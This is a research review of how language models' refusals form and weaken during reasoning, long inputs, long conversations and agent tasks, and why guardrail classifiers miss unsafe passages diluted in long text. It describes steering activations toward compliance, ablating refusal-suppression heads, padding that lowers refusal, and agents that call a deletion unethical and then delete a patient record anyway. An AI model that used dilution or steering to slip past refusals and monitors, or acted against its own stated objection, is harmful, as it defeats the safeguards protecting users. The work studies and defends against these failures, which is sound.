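Models often appear to weigh whether to refuse in their reasoning traces. To test whether this weighing affects the answer, Ri and colleagues had three large models label each sentence in the traces for 500 prompts as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Only 15 to 34% of traces, depending on the model, contained a swing between refusal and compliance. For each swing, the team cut the trace just before and just after it and generated 100 answers from each cut.

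Between 71 and 92% of the swings produced no statistically significant change in the refusal rate. About three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of answers already fell on one side. The swings that had an effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the words suggested, so real deliberation occurs, but rarely.

This test can miss some of the trace's influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that reasoning models often regenerate an idea after an experimenter removes the sentence expressing it, and proposes measuring what happens when the idea is absent from the entire trace. A safety remark that repeats an earlier one would appear to have no effect in a before-and-after comparison, even if the refusal depended on the idea they share.

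Another probe study, *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), found that the outcome becomes clear more slowly. It trained a probe on complete traces from s1.1-7B, a model that learned to reason from 1,000 mathematics and science examples, and applied it to partial ones. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of safe answers it catches with the share of its "safe" labels that are correct, rose roughly linearly from 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Guessing scored about 27 on the same benchmark, so the start of the trace was informative but far from decisive.

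The outcome became predictable at the same relative point in traces with budgets of 500 and 4,000 tokens, which suggests that progress through the reasoning matters more than the number of tokens. If each token weakened refusal slightly, the eightfold difference in budget should have shifted that point.

### A drop at the last tokens

Yin and colleagues place the critical moment at the other end of the trace. Their probe takes the activation $h$ at one token and computes

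$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They call this probability the refusal score. The training activations came from the last token of each example, after the fixed tokens that close the trace. Half of the examples were harmful requests that the model had refused, and half were harmless requests with ordinary answers. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly, and the team then applied it to every token of the prompt and the trace.

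In poorly aligned models, including the two DeepSeek distillations, the score rose, levelled off about as high as in related models with better alignment, and then fell sharply at the final tokens of the reasoning. The drop was largest in the deeper layers. In Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, the score dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose as the reasoning ended.

The closing tokens are the same in every trace, so whatever lowers the score there must come from earlier text through attention. The team therefore applied the probe separately to each attention head's output at the drop. A few heads, which the team calls refusal suppression heads, pushed strongly against refusal.

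They then set the output of the most suppressive heads to zero. Removing about 3% of heads brought the share of harmful outputs below 10%. Without intervention, the two DeepSeek models produced harmful outputs for 19 to 38% of requests, depending on the model and test set. This is better causal evidence than the probe readings because removing heads changes what the model does. But the experiment used only harmful requests, so we can't tell whether the altered models also refuse more harmless ones. Yin and colleagues note that the same activations serve several tasks, that models can compensate for missing heads, and that removing too many makes the output collapse. For practical use, they prefer training models on the examples with the largest late drop.

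When the team cut the reasoning short by inserting the closing tokens early, the drop in the refusal score shrank and the models refused more often. On their account of the heads, this happens because a shorter trace contains less planning toward an answer for the heads to carry to the closing tokens. On this view, length matters only because planning accumulates in the trace and takes effect at the closing tokens. The refusal score stays high until then, whereas a theory of gradual decay predicts that it would fall steadily.

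The high plateau is harder to interpret than the drop, however. The probe's training set paired refusals only with harmful requests and ordinary answers only with harmless ones, so the probe may have learned to recognize harm as much as refusal. Halfway through a trace about a harmful request, a high score might mean only that the text is about something harmful. The score should follow the outcome more closely at the closing tokens, where the team trained the probe. A model that leaned toward compliance all along could therefore produce the same plateau and drop.

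### The written trace as a carrier of refusal

The other experiments mostly treat the trace as a place to take readings. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, asked how much of the refusal resides in the written text itself. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused and computed a refusal direction from the end of the instruction. They then steered the model, which means that they shifted its activations along that direction, here toward compliance. Across the conditions, they varied what happened to the trace:

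| Trace | Steering while the model answers | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

Refusal depends partly on the text of the trace and partly on the model's activations. Steering reversed 70% of refusals without a trace, but only 39% with the original trace in place, or 43% when the steering direction was taken from the end of the trace. The original text evidently made refusals harder to reverse, since its objections were still in context as the model generated the answer. When the model generated a new trace under steering, nearly all refusals were reversed, and the new trace alone still reversed 48% after steering stopped.

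The experiment did not measure the model's compliance with no trace and no steering, which would have been a useful comparison. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* suggests that this rate would have been low, because it found this model and two relatives much safer with their traces disabled than with them enabled, though it used different prompts. The rates in the table are the best from any layer, and the classifier that scored the answers agreed with human labels in 86% of 50 test cases. The gaps of 20 to 50 points between conditions are probably real, but the exact rates could easily differ in another model or with another scorer.

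The two studies seem to contradict each other, since the trace protects refusal in one and weakens it in the other. The choice of requests can explain this. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refuses after reasoning, so nearly all of their original traces should lead toward refusal. In a more mixed set, many traces lead toward an answer, and the text reinforces compliance just as it reinforces refusal in theirs.

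However, reading the trace is an unreliable way to predict what the model will do. In an example from Chan and colleagues, the model writes in its trace that a request is illegal and that it should not respond, then answers anyway. In their tests, GPT-4.1 and human readers predicted outcomes from the text less well than the probe did from activations.

The steering experiment suggests that what a trace discusses can counteract the decay proposed by the gradual-decay theory. Unlike a trace about something else, a trace that keeps returning to the harm of a request places reminders close to the answer, so the model doesn't have to rely on a signal from an increasingly distant prompt.

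### Why the studies disagree

The findings of early locking and a late drop most likely conflict because of how the probes were designed. Ri and colleagues trained their probe on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, so it could not score well by recognizing harm alone. Yin and colleagues' training set did not separate harm from refusal. Both results could therefore be correct if the model represents harm throughout the trace and its eventual compliance is predictable from the start. Ri and colleagues regard the two findings as complementary. A direct test would be to train probes at several positions in the same model, using only harmful requests with both outcomes.

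*First Token Matters* (2026) tracked projections onto a refusal direction in DeepSeek distillations and linked unsafe behaviour to a fall around the first generated token, whereas Yin's drop came at the end of the trace. In the 8B model, the projection also fell noticeably on harmless requests, although this pattern was less consistent across models than the fall on harmful ones. Some of the change at the start and end of a trace may therefore come from the switch between prompt, reasoning and answer rather than from a loss of refusal.

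The choice of prompts explains much of the difference between Ri's results and Yamaguchi's. GPT-OSS-20B's decision forms early for the broad set of prompts that Ri and colleagues used, but gradually for those that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected because the trace determines the outcome. Difficulty may also matter. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a model's final answer can be read from its activations early in the trace for easy recall questions, but much less so for hard questions that require several steps. Early commitment also occurs outside safety. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a software tool. When they steered the model to the opposite choice, its trace often justified that choice.

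None of the four refusal studies used requests whose harm a model has to piece together from a long input. With such requests, a model would have the most reason to leave the decision open, and greater reasoning effort helped OpenAI's models most.

The best evidence for gradual decay comes from traces with long stretches of unrelated reasoning. Zhao and colleagues measured the refusal component at the last token of the input in Qwen3-14B and found that it fell as unrelated reasoning grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. Yin and Ri each plot ordinary traces, which mostly concern the request, and rescale them all to the same length, which would hide an effect that depends on the absolute number of tokens. Gradual decay remains plausible when a lot of unrelated text accumulates, but it does not describe how models usually reach or lose a refusal while reasoning about the request.

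## Do models refuse less when the input is longer?

Long inputs allow a more direct test of gradual decay than reasoning traces do, because experimenters can add unrelated text, or padding, without changing the request. In a comparison of 15 models, most still withheld help with openly harmful requests after 64,000 tokens of padding. They did much worse when they had to infer the harmful aim, and padding lowered those scores further. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, show no common trend, since padding made one refuse far more often and another far less.

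### Explicit and inferred requests

Fu and colleagues ran the 15-model comparison with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, first without padding and then in inputs of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. Each request had one explicit version that stated the harmful aim and three inferred versions that left the model to work it out from the input. As in their earlier experiment on reasoning effort, only full compliance counted as unsafe.

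On explicit requests, the average share of safe answers was 100% without padding, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. On inferred requests it was 55%, 43% and 42%. Having to infer the aim therefore cost 45 points before the team added any padding, and the longest padding cost another 13. The averages hide large differences between models. In this table, the figures for inferred requests are averages over the three versions:

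| Model | Explicit, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no padding | Inferred, 16,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 8% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |

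Gemini 3 Flash is the clear exception on explicit requests. Without padding, it fully complied with none of them, but it fully complied with 28 at 16,000 tokens and 45 at 64,000. It alone accounts for more than half of the average fall. Such steep decay on openly harmful requests was unusual in this group, but AdvBench is so easy that it may not show some weakening in the other models.

On inferred requests, most of the weakening in refusal occurs by 16,000 tokens. Between 16,000 and 64,000, only the two GPT-OSS models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more than five points, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 partly recovered. Some models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, already scored too low at 16,000 tokens to fall much further. Still, if each added token weakened refusal by a similar amount, the last 48,000 tokens should have lowered scores more than the first 16,000 did. One possible explanation is that the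 clues to the harmful aim stand out when the model has nothing else to read, and a moderate amount of other text is enough to hide them.

The rising scores of Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are harder to interpret because an incomplete or mistaken answer counts as safe. These models may have become more cautious as the input grew longer, or they may have failed more often to work out what the request was.

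Losing track of information in long inputs does not seem to fully explain why some models' scores fell. If a model refused less only because it never worked out the request's aim, it should also fail on harmless tasks that require the same reasoning. Fu and colleagues built harmless counterparts from the same subject areas, and GPT-OSS-20B worked out their aims in 95–100% of cases at every length. On the matching harmful requests, its share of safe answers fell from 86–91% without padding to 40–53% at 64,000 tokens, depending on the version. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar contrast.

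The models could therefore find and combine the information, but they became less reliable at declining a request after understanding its aim. The scoring supports this too, since a model can hardly comply fully with a request it has not understood. However, the harmless tasks cannot show how a model processed any particular harmful one, so it may have missed the harm or noticed it and complied anyway. In the team's analysis of GPT-OSS-20B's traces, described earlier, missed harm was the more common failure at low and medium effort.

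GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on harmless tasks that the input stated outright fell from 95% without padding to 75% at 64,000 tokens. If it also missed some explicit harmful requests, those cases would have counted as safe. Its 99% safety score on explicit requests at that length may therefore partly reflect requests it never found, which would make refusal look steadier than it was.

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found low safety at more modest lengths. It tested 16 models on 1,543 cases covering seven types of safety problem and six types of long-input task. The inputs averaged 5,424 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens, and most models responded safely in fewer than 55% of cases. Models that did well on short inputs did not reliably do well on these. Longer inputs and context related to the subject of the request could each make responses less safe. The low overall rate does not measure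 the effect of length alone, because long-document tasks differ from short harmful questions in other ways too.

### Long conversations

A conversation also lengthens the input, because the model receives the earlier turns again each time it replies. Unlike padding, those turns usually concern the same subject as the latest request, and they contain the model's own answers, which may include a refusal or help with part of the request.

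In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade "as the back-and-forth grows". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period. OpenAI published the statement after people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. The statement included no measurements, so it is good evidence that OpenAI had seen the problem, but not of how common it was or how many messages it took.

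Later figures from developers are more specific but hard to compare. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, with single messages and with whole conversations. In the conversations, another Claude model played a user with a set persona and objectives. The table gives the share of acceptable results on two sensitive subjects, first without a system prompt and then with the one Anthropic uses on its consumer site, claude.ai:

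| Subject | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |

The drop from single messages to conversations looks like decay, but part of it would appear even if the model never changed. A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. Suppose that it has a constant 95% chance of responding well at each turn, independently of the others. Over ten turns, it would pass

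$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

or 60% of conversations, without becoming any less safe as the conversation went on. The simulated user also tries to steer the model, and the two tests use different rubrics. To measure decay, a tester would need the failure rate at each turn, ideally for the same request placed early in some conversations and late in others.

The transcripts are better evidence than the rates. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted. In the first case the model did abandon an earlier judgement, although pressure from the user may have caused this more than length did. The reviewers found neither pattern pervasive. On the same tests, the system prompt raised the self-harm result from 60% to 94%, a gap too wide to be chance even with margins of error of 14 and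 7 points. The model could evidently handle most of these conversations, but it needed instructions to do so reliably.

OpenAI has reported progress since its 2025 statement. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company said an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that further training had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It did not publish the starting rates. A rate can rise by 50% only if it starts at two-thirds or lower, so the newer test was probably much harder than the one behind the 95% figure.

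That harder test resembles the inferred requests of Fu and colleagues. OpenAI was trying to improve how ChatGPT handles a message that seems ordinary by itself but takes on a different meaning after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. The model has to connect such a message with something it read much earlier. A longer conversation can make this harder by putting more text between the two, but it can also supply more of the evidence the model needs.

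OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports gains over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. It also describes Astra as much more resistant to adversarial prompts, including "across longer trajectories". In one test, automated attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, and OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt within a given budget. This test measures resistance to repeated attempts, which is related to the effect of length but not the same. These results suggest that newer models handle long interactions better, but they don't show whether a model's refusal rate now stays level as a conversation gets longer.

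### Agents with padded tasks

Agents accumulate long contexts as they work, since every document they open and every tool result becomes part of the input. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) studied how this affects refusal using AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require several steps with simulated tools, such as a web search or a social media account. The study used the easiest version of the benchmark's 44 public test tasks, which included detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, to make failures from poor planning less likely. It then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, within the limit of what each model could accept.

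The main results use random tokens placed after the task:

| Model | Refusal without padding | Refusal as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% | Rose to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% | Fell to about 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Low | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's input limit | Fell by 10 points |
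| GPT-5 | Very high | Did not fall, up to 150,000 tokens | Stable to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

The paper's two figures for Grok 4 Fast are inconsistent. In the abstract, its refusal rate falls from about 80% to about 10%, but in the results section it falls by half, which would leave it at about 40%. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain.

Grok's fall in refusals and GPT-4.1-nano's rise are both easy to misread. Although Grok refused less, its score on the harmful tasks stayed close to its unpadded level and then dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks collapsed over the same range, so at the longest lengths Grok was failing to do the work as well as failing to refuse. A model that was better at using long inputs might have completed more of the harmful tasks after the same drop in refusals.

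GPT-4.1-nano refused more as its performance fell. By 200,000 tokens, its performance had halved on harmless tasks and fallen to about a third on harmful ones. With 800,000 tokens of padding, it refused less than at 200,000, although its performance kept falling. Growing caution would not explain the losses on harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. For example, a model that can no longer follow the task may reply that it cannot help, and a judge could count that reply as a refusal. GPT-4.1-nano also judged its own replies, although it did so without the padding.

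DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to the pattern that would worry a developer most. As the input grew to 50,000 tokens, the model refused slightly less often and completed somewhat more of the harmful tasks, while remaining fairly competent at harmless ones. This trend reversed as the input approached the model's 128,000-token limit.

The kind of padding also mattered for GPT-4.1-nano, though it made no consistent difference for Grok. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most harmful work with fiction, followed by encyclopedia articles and textbooks related to the task's subject, then random tokens, and finally a list of other tasks. The task list tests more than length, because the model has to ignore competing instructions, some of them harmful. Since random tokens reduced performance more than fiction did, the main results may exaggerate how quickly an agent fails when its context contains ordinary documents.

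Hadeliya and colleagues also compared random padding before and after the task. In both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, the score on harmful tasks fell more slowly when the padding came first. They suggest that this is because the instructions are then close to the point where the agent carries them out. The comparison measured how much of the harmful work the agents completed, so it doesn't show which position produced more refusals. It does suggest that when a harmful request follows a long working history, as in everyday use, an agent is more capable of carrying it out than the main results imply.

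These experiments tested four models through online services that may apply their own safety filters, so a change in refusal could come from a filter rather than the model. Even so, the models differed too much to support a single trend with length. The results on harmless tasks also show that a refusal rate for a long input means little unless the model can still do ordinary work at that length.

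### Refusing late, and acting after a refusal

An agent can refuse after it has done part of a task. Hadeliya and colleagues call a refusal delayed if the agent used at least one tool first. For example, it might search for information needed for a harmful post and then decline to publish the post. AgentHarm can give such a run partial credit for the completed steps, but the run counts the same as an immediate refusal in the refusal rate.

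Only a small percentage of refusals were delayed, but their share grew with length, especially in Grok. The team attributes this to long contexts making agents worse at recognizing harm from the task description, so that they notice it only when they reach a more obviously harmful step. A simpler possibility is that immediate refusals became rarer while the number of delayed ones stayed the same, which would also raise the delayed share. In either case, the agent refuses fewer harmful tasks before starting them.

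Models can also object to a request and then act on it anyway. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked seven older models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 all objected but used tools anyway. In the run the paper describes in detail, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, read the database several times, and finally wrote code to remove the record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3 refused and took no action. Mistral-7B neither objected nor acted.

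The scoring was strict: any tool use on this task counted as a failure, even just reading a file. The agent's design also contributed, because a refusal did not end the run. After writing a short plan, each model could keep calling tools for up to ten turns, even if it had refused in the plan. Three of the four models that acted after refusing also repeated an identical tool call at least three times in a row. Llama-3.1 did the same on a harmless task, calculating an average profit, so some of the activity after a refusal may be a failure to stop calling tools rather than a reversal of the refusal.

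The experiment by Yu and colleagues cannot establish the gradual erosion of safety they describe, because it used one plainly malicious task, ran each model on it once under the main protocol, and did not vary length. It does show that an agent's words and actions can diverge within ten turns, so a test that checks only for refusal wording would count these four runs as safe. OpenAI's agent tests for GPT-6 Astra avoid this problem by scoring a model's actions as well as its final response.

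## Why harm detectors miss unsafe passages in long texts

A guardrail is a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. Developers use guardrails to block harmful text that the main model's training fails to stop. Guardrails give the cleanest test of whether length makes harm harder to detect. Results for chat models and agents are harder to interpret, because a longer context may also make those models more willing to comply or less able to do the task. Neither explanation applies to a guardrail, which has no user to help and no task to finish.

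### An unsafe passage in harmless text

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) is the most detailed test so far. It covers 13 open guardrails, two of which can run at a strict or a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations. The team took short samples, already labeled safe or unsafe, from 17 existing safety benchmarks and placed each at one of five positions in Wikipedia text. The combined texts ran from 256 to 32,768 words. To keep the filler harmless, the team discarded every excerpt that any of several guardrails flagged.

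Unsafe recall is the share of texts with an unsafe passage that a guardrail labels unsafe. From the shortest texts to the longest, it fell by 50 points on average across the 15 settings. These six show how much guardrails differ:

| Guardrail | 256 words | About 1,000 | About 4,000 | About 16,000 | About 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
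| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

LlamaGuard3 lost almost half its recall by 1,000 words, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard hardly changed until the longest texts. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard reasons before it gives a label, but that alone can't explain its stability, because two other guardrails that write out their reasoning lost 44 and 63 points. The decline wasn't steady for every guardrail, although the paper calls it monotonic. NemotronGuardV2 recovered eight points after 4,000 words, and two other guardrails rose slightly between the last two lengths in the table.

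Safe recall, the share of texts with a safe passage that a guardrail labels safe, changed by only about one point on average. It rose in 11 of the 15 settings, by as much as 17 points, so most guardrails shifted toward labeling texts safe as the texts grew longer, rather than simply becoming erratic.

In the other four settings, safe recall fell, partly because the guardrails stopped producing usable labels. At the longest length, 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuardV3's did not follow the required format. Chen and colleagues counted these outputs as wrong regardless of the correct label. WildGuard's recall of nearly zero therefore includes both unsafe texts it labeled safe and texts for which its output was unreadable. A deployed system could block or recheck a text when the output is unreadable, which would make those failures less dangerous than labeling an unsafe text "safe".

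### The passage's share of the text, and length itself

Adding filler makes the text longer and the unsafe passage a smaller share of it. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of a 256-word text but 0.3% of a 32,768-word text. To separate the two effects, the team built a second set of texts by repeating the unsafe passage until it filled the target length, so the whole text was unsafe at every length.

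Average unsafe recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with harmless filler and from 85.4% to 67.5% with repetition. (The filler averages exclude the two loose settings, so they start above the 73.1% average for all 15.) Recall therefore fell with length even when nothing diluted the harmful content, but by 18 points rather than 51. If the two effects add up, the passage's shrinking share of the text accounts for the other 33 points, or about two-thirds of the decline with filler.

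The split is approximate. Repetition gives a guardrail hundreds of chances to detect the same harm, some at positions where it detects harm well, so the control may understate the effect of length on detecting a single passage. But a paragraph repeated hundreds of times is also an unusual input, which may account for some of the 18 points.

Other measurements also suggest that detection depends on how much of the text is unsafe. The guardrails caught 73.7% of cases when unsafe text made up at least half of a prompt, but 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. For answers, the figures were 83.5% and 33.6%. The subject of the filler mattered much less, with recall two to four points higher for Wikipedia text related to the unsafe passage than for random text. In a smaller test of six guardrails, recall fell by 41 points with real conversations as filler, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese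 text, so the decline isn't limited to English encyclopedia articles.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found dilution in general-purpose models too. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were toxic, offensive or hateful. When they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. The models still flagged roughly the right number of sentences, but often flagged the wrong ones. A system that checks only how many sentences a detector flags could miss this failure.

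Detectors often perform poorly on much longer inputs, but some do not. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, including requests inside code that brought the input close to a million tokens. One probe, which takes a weighted average over the activations of all tokens, missed 10% of attacks in short inputs and 88% in long ones. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model, prompted to act as a detector, missed 11% and 55%. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% and 6%. The short and long sets contain different requests, so small differences mean little, but Flash evidently avoided the large increase in missed attacks seen with the other two detectors.

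Length can also hurt a detector when the harm is not diluted. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a guardrail that compares a prompt's activations with those of 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples, all of them short. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, its AUROC fell from 0.742 to 0.554, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A different method could still find clear signs of harm in the first, middle and last parts of these prompts. Using long examples for long prompts raised the guardrail's AUROC to 0.722 without retraining. Most of the loss therefore came from comparing long texts with short ones, a form of poor length generalization. This detector is unusual in relying directly on stored examples, but guardrails trained mainly on short texts could have a related weakness, which would help to explain the 18 points lost under repetition.

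In everyday use, the added text is often documents that a search system retrieves to help a model answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that placing such documents around a request changed guardrails' verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average (range 3 to 24%). Most of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the share of harmful requests that the guardrails missed rose by about seven percentage points. As in *LongGuard*, guardrails based on GPT-OSS were steadier than the Llama Guard family.

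### From attention to the label

Chen and colleagues then looked inside six of the guardrails to see how filler changes the label. For unsafe texts, they measured how much attention the model puts on the unsafe passage, how strongly it favours the label "unsafe", and which label it gives.

The researchers measured attention from the last token of the input, where the guardrail produces its label, and averaged it over all heads and layers. Between the shortest and longest texts, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, and the filler's share rose. The texts had grown 128 times longer, so the passage still received a far larger share than it would have if attention were spread evenly. In the repetition control, attention on unsafe text did not fall.

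The second quantity is the margin between the model's scores, or logits, for the two labels:

$$m = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe})$$

The guardrail answers "unsafe" when $m$ is above zero. At a margin of 2, "unsafe" is about 7.4 times as likely as "safe", and at a margin of −1, "safe" is about 2.7 times as likely. Diluting the texts with filler shrank the margins in all six guardrails, and in several the margins fell below zero for many texts, which flips the label to "safe". With repetition, most margins stayed level or rose slightly. Shrinking margins explain the loss from dilution but not the smaller loss under repetition, which must have another cause or come mainly from guardrails outside these six.

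Attention and margin both fall as length grows, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The team therefore computed partial correlations, which remove the part of each measure that length can predict. Across 48 combinations of guardrail and length, the partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and unsafe recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. The correlation between margin and recall is expected, since the sign of the margin decides the label. The other two are more informative, but the 48 points come from only six guardrails, and removing the effect of length does not remove lasting differences between models. A guardrail that is better in general could have both higher attention and higher recall. The team describes the result as consistent with a causal chain, not as proof of one.

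Two masking experiments provide stronger evidence. In texts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, the six guardrails caught 47.8% of unsafe passages. When the team masked the filler, leaving only the unsafe passage and the guardrail's own instructions visible, the guardrails caught 70.2%. When the team masked the passage and left an equal amount of random filler visible, the rate fell to 24.0%. Shortening the visible text therefore helped only when the passage remained in it. The 24.0% is surprisingly high for texts whose only unsafe part was hidden. Either the masking left some trace of the passage in the activations of other tokens, or it caused false alarms.

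The second intervention changed only a few attention heads. For each head, the team compared the attention per token on the passage with the attention per token on the filler:

$$\sigma = \frac{A_{\text{passage}} / n_{\text{passage}}}{A_{\text{filler}} / n_{\text{filler}}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of attention and $n$ the number of tokens. A head that puts 20% of its attention on a 100-token passage and 60% on 9,900 tokens of filler has a $\sigma$ of 33. The team selected the 5% of heads with the highest $\sigma$ across all lengths. Most lie somewhat past the middle of the network. Comparisons with the original models show that guardrail training mainly strengthened heads that already focused on such passages.

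Multiplying these heads' attention to the unsafe passage by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in an equal number of random heads had almost no effect, so the selected heads do help produce the label. But even the largest boost recovered less than a third of the 22 points gained by showing the passage alone, so weak attention in these heads at the final token is only part of the problem.

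### Checking in chunks and sharpening heads

The simplest remedy is to increase the unsafe passage's share of the text the guardrail checks at one time. Chunking does this by splitting the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, running the guardrail on each, and labeling the whole text unsafe if any piece is. A 100-word passage that makes up 0.3% of the full text can make up 39% of a 256-word chunk.

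The other remedy sharpens attention in the selected heads by dividing their attention scores by a number $\tau$ below 1 before the softmax, which widens the gaps between the scores. In the earlier example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, setting $\tau = 0.5$ raises the largest weight from about 0.67 to 0.87. Unlike the intervention above, this doesn't require anyone to know where the unsafe passage is, but it relies on the selected heads already giving that passage higher scores than the filler.

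The best settings varied with text length, so Chen and colleagues used a lookup table to choose each guardrail's settings based on the text's length and whether it was a prompt or an answer. The guardrail first checks the whole text. If it labels the text "unsafe", that verdict is final; otherwise, the text goes through chunking or sharpening. The results table shows averages for six guardrails. F1 is calculated for the label "unsafe", and a false alarm is a safe text not labeled "safe".

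| | No remedy | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, Wikipedia test | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| False alarms, Wikipedia test | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| F1, padded reasoning-model outputs | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| False alarms, padded reasoning-model outputs | 24.9% | 23.7% | 15.8% |
| Tokens processed at about 32,000 words | 1× | 2.9× | 1.8× |

Across five benchmarks, including two made up entirely of adversarial prompts, chunking improved the main score by an average of 22 points and sharpening improved it by 13. Most of the gain came from guardrails that had been failing. With chunking, NemotronGuardV3 gained 40 points, while PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust, gained nothing. False alarms on reasoning-model outputs fell even though neither remedy can overturn an "unsafe" verdict, probably because a second reading produced usable labels for safe texts on which the guardrail's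 first output had been unreadable.

Splitting a text into chunks raises the false alarm rate because each chunk is another chance for a mistake. If a guardrail wrongly flags just 0.3% of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent, it will raise a false alarm on 79% of harmless texts with 512 chunks. The measured rate was similar when the longest texts were split into 64-word chunks, with false alarms on 75% of the safe ones. With 512-word chunks, the rate was 35%. Rates could be higher on ordinary documents, because the Wikipedia filler used in the test had already passed screening by several guardrails. For a service in which nearly all long texts are harmless, the false alarms could outweigh the gain in recall.

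Kramár and colleagues found the same trade-off with probes. Using the highest score at any token, instead of the average, kept the rest of a long input from diluting the score of a harmful request. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. Another averaged scores over windows of ten tokens and used the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless inputs, even though it was trained only on shorter texts. How a detector combines local scores can therefore matter as much as whether it scores locally.

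Chunking works with any guardrail, including one that a company offers only as an online service. The other remedy, sharpening, requires access to the model's attention.

### Harm spread across chunks

Chunking assumes that at least one piece looks unsafe by itself. With $f(c_i) = 1$ for a chunk that the guardrail labels unsafe and 0 for one it labels safe, the "any unsafe" rule is

$$g(x) = \max_i f(c_i)$$

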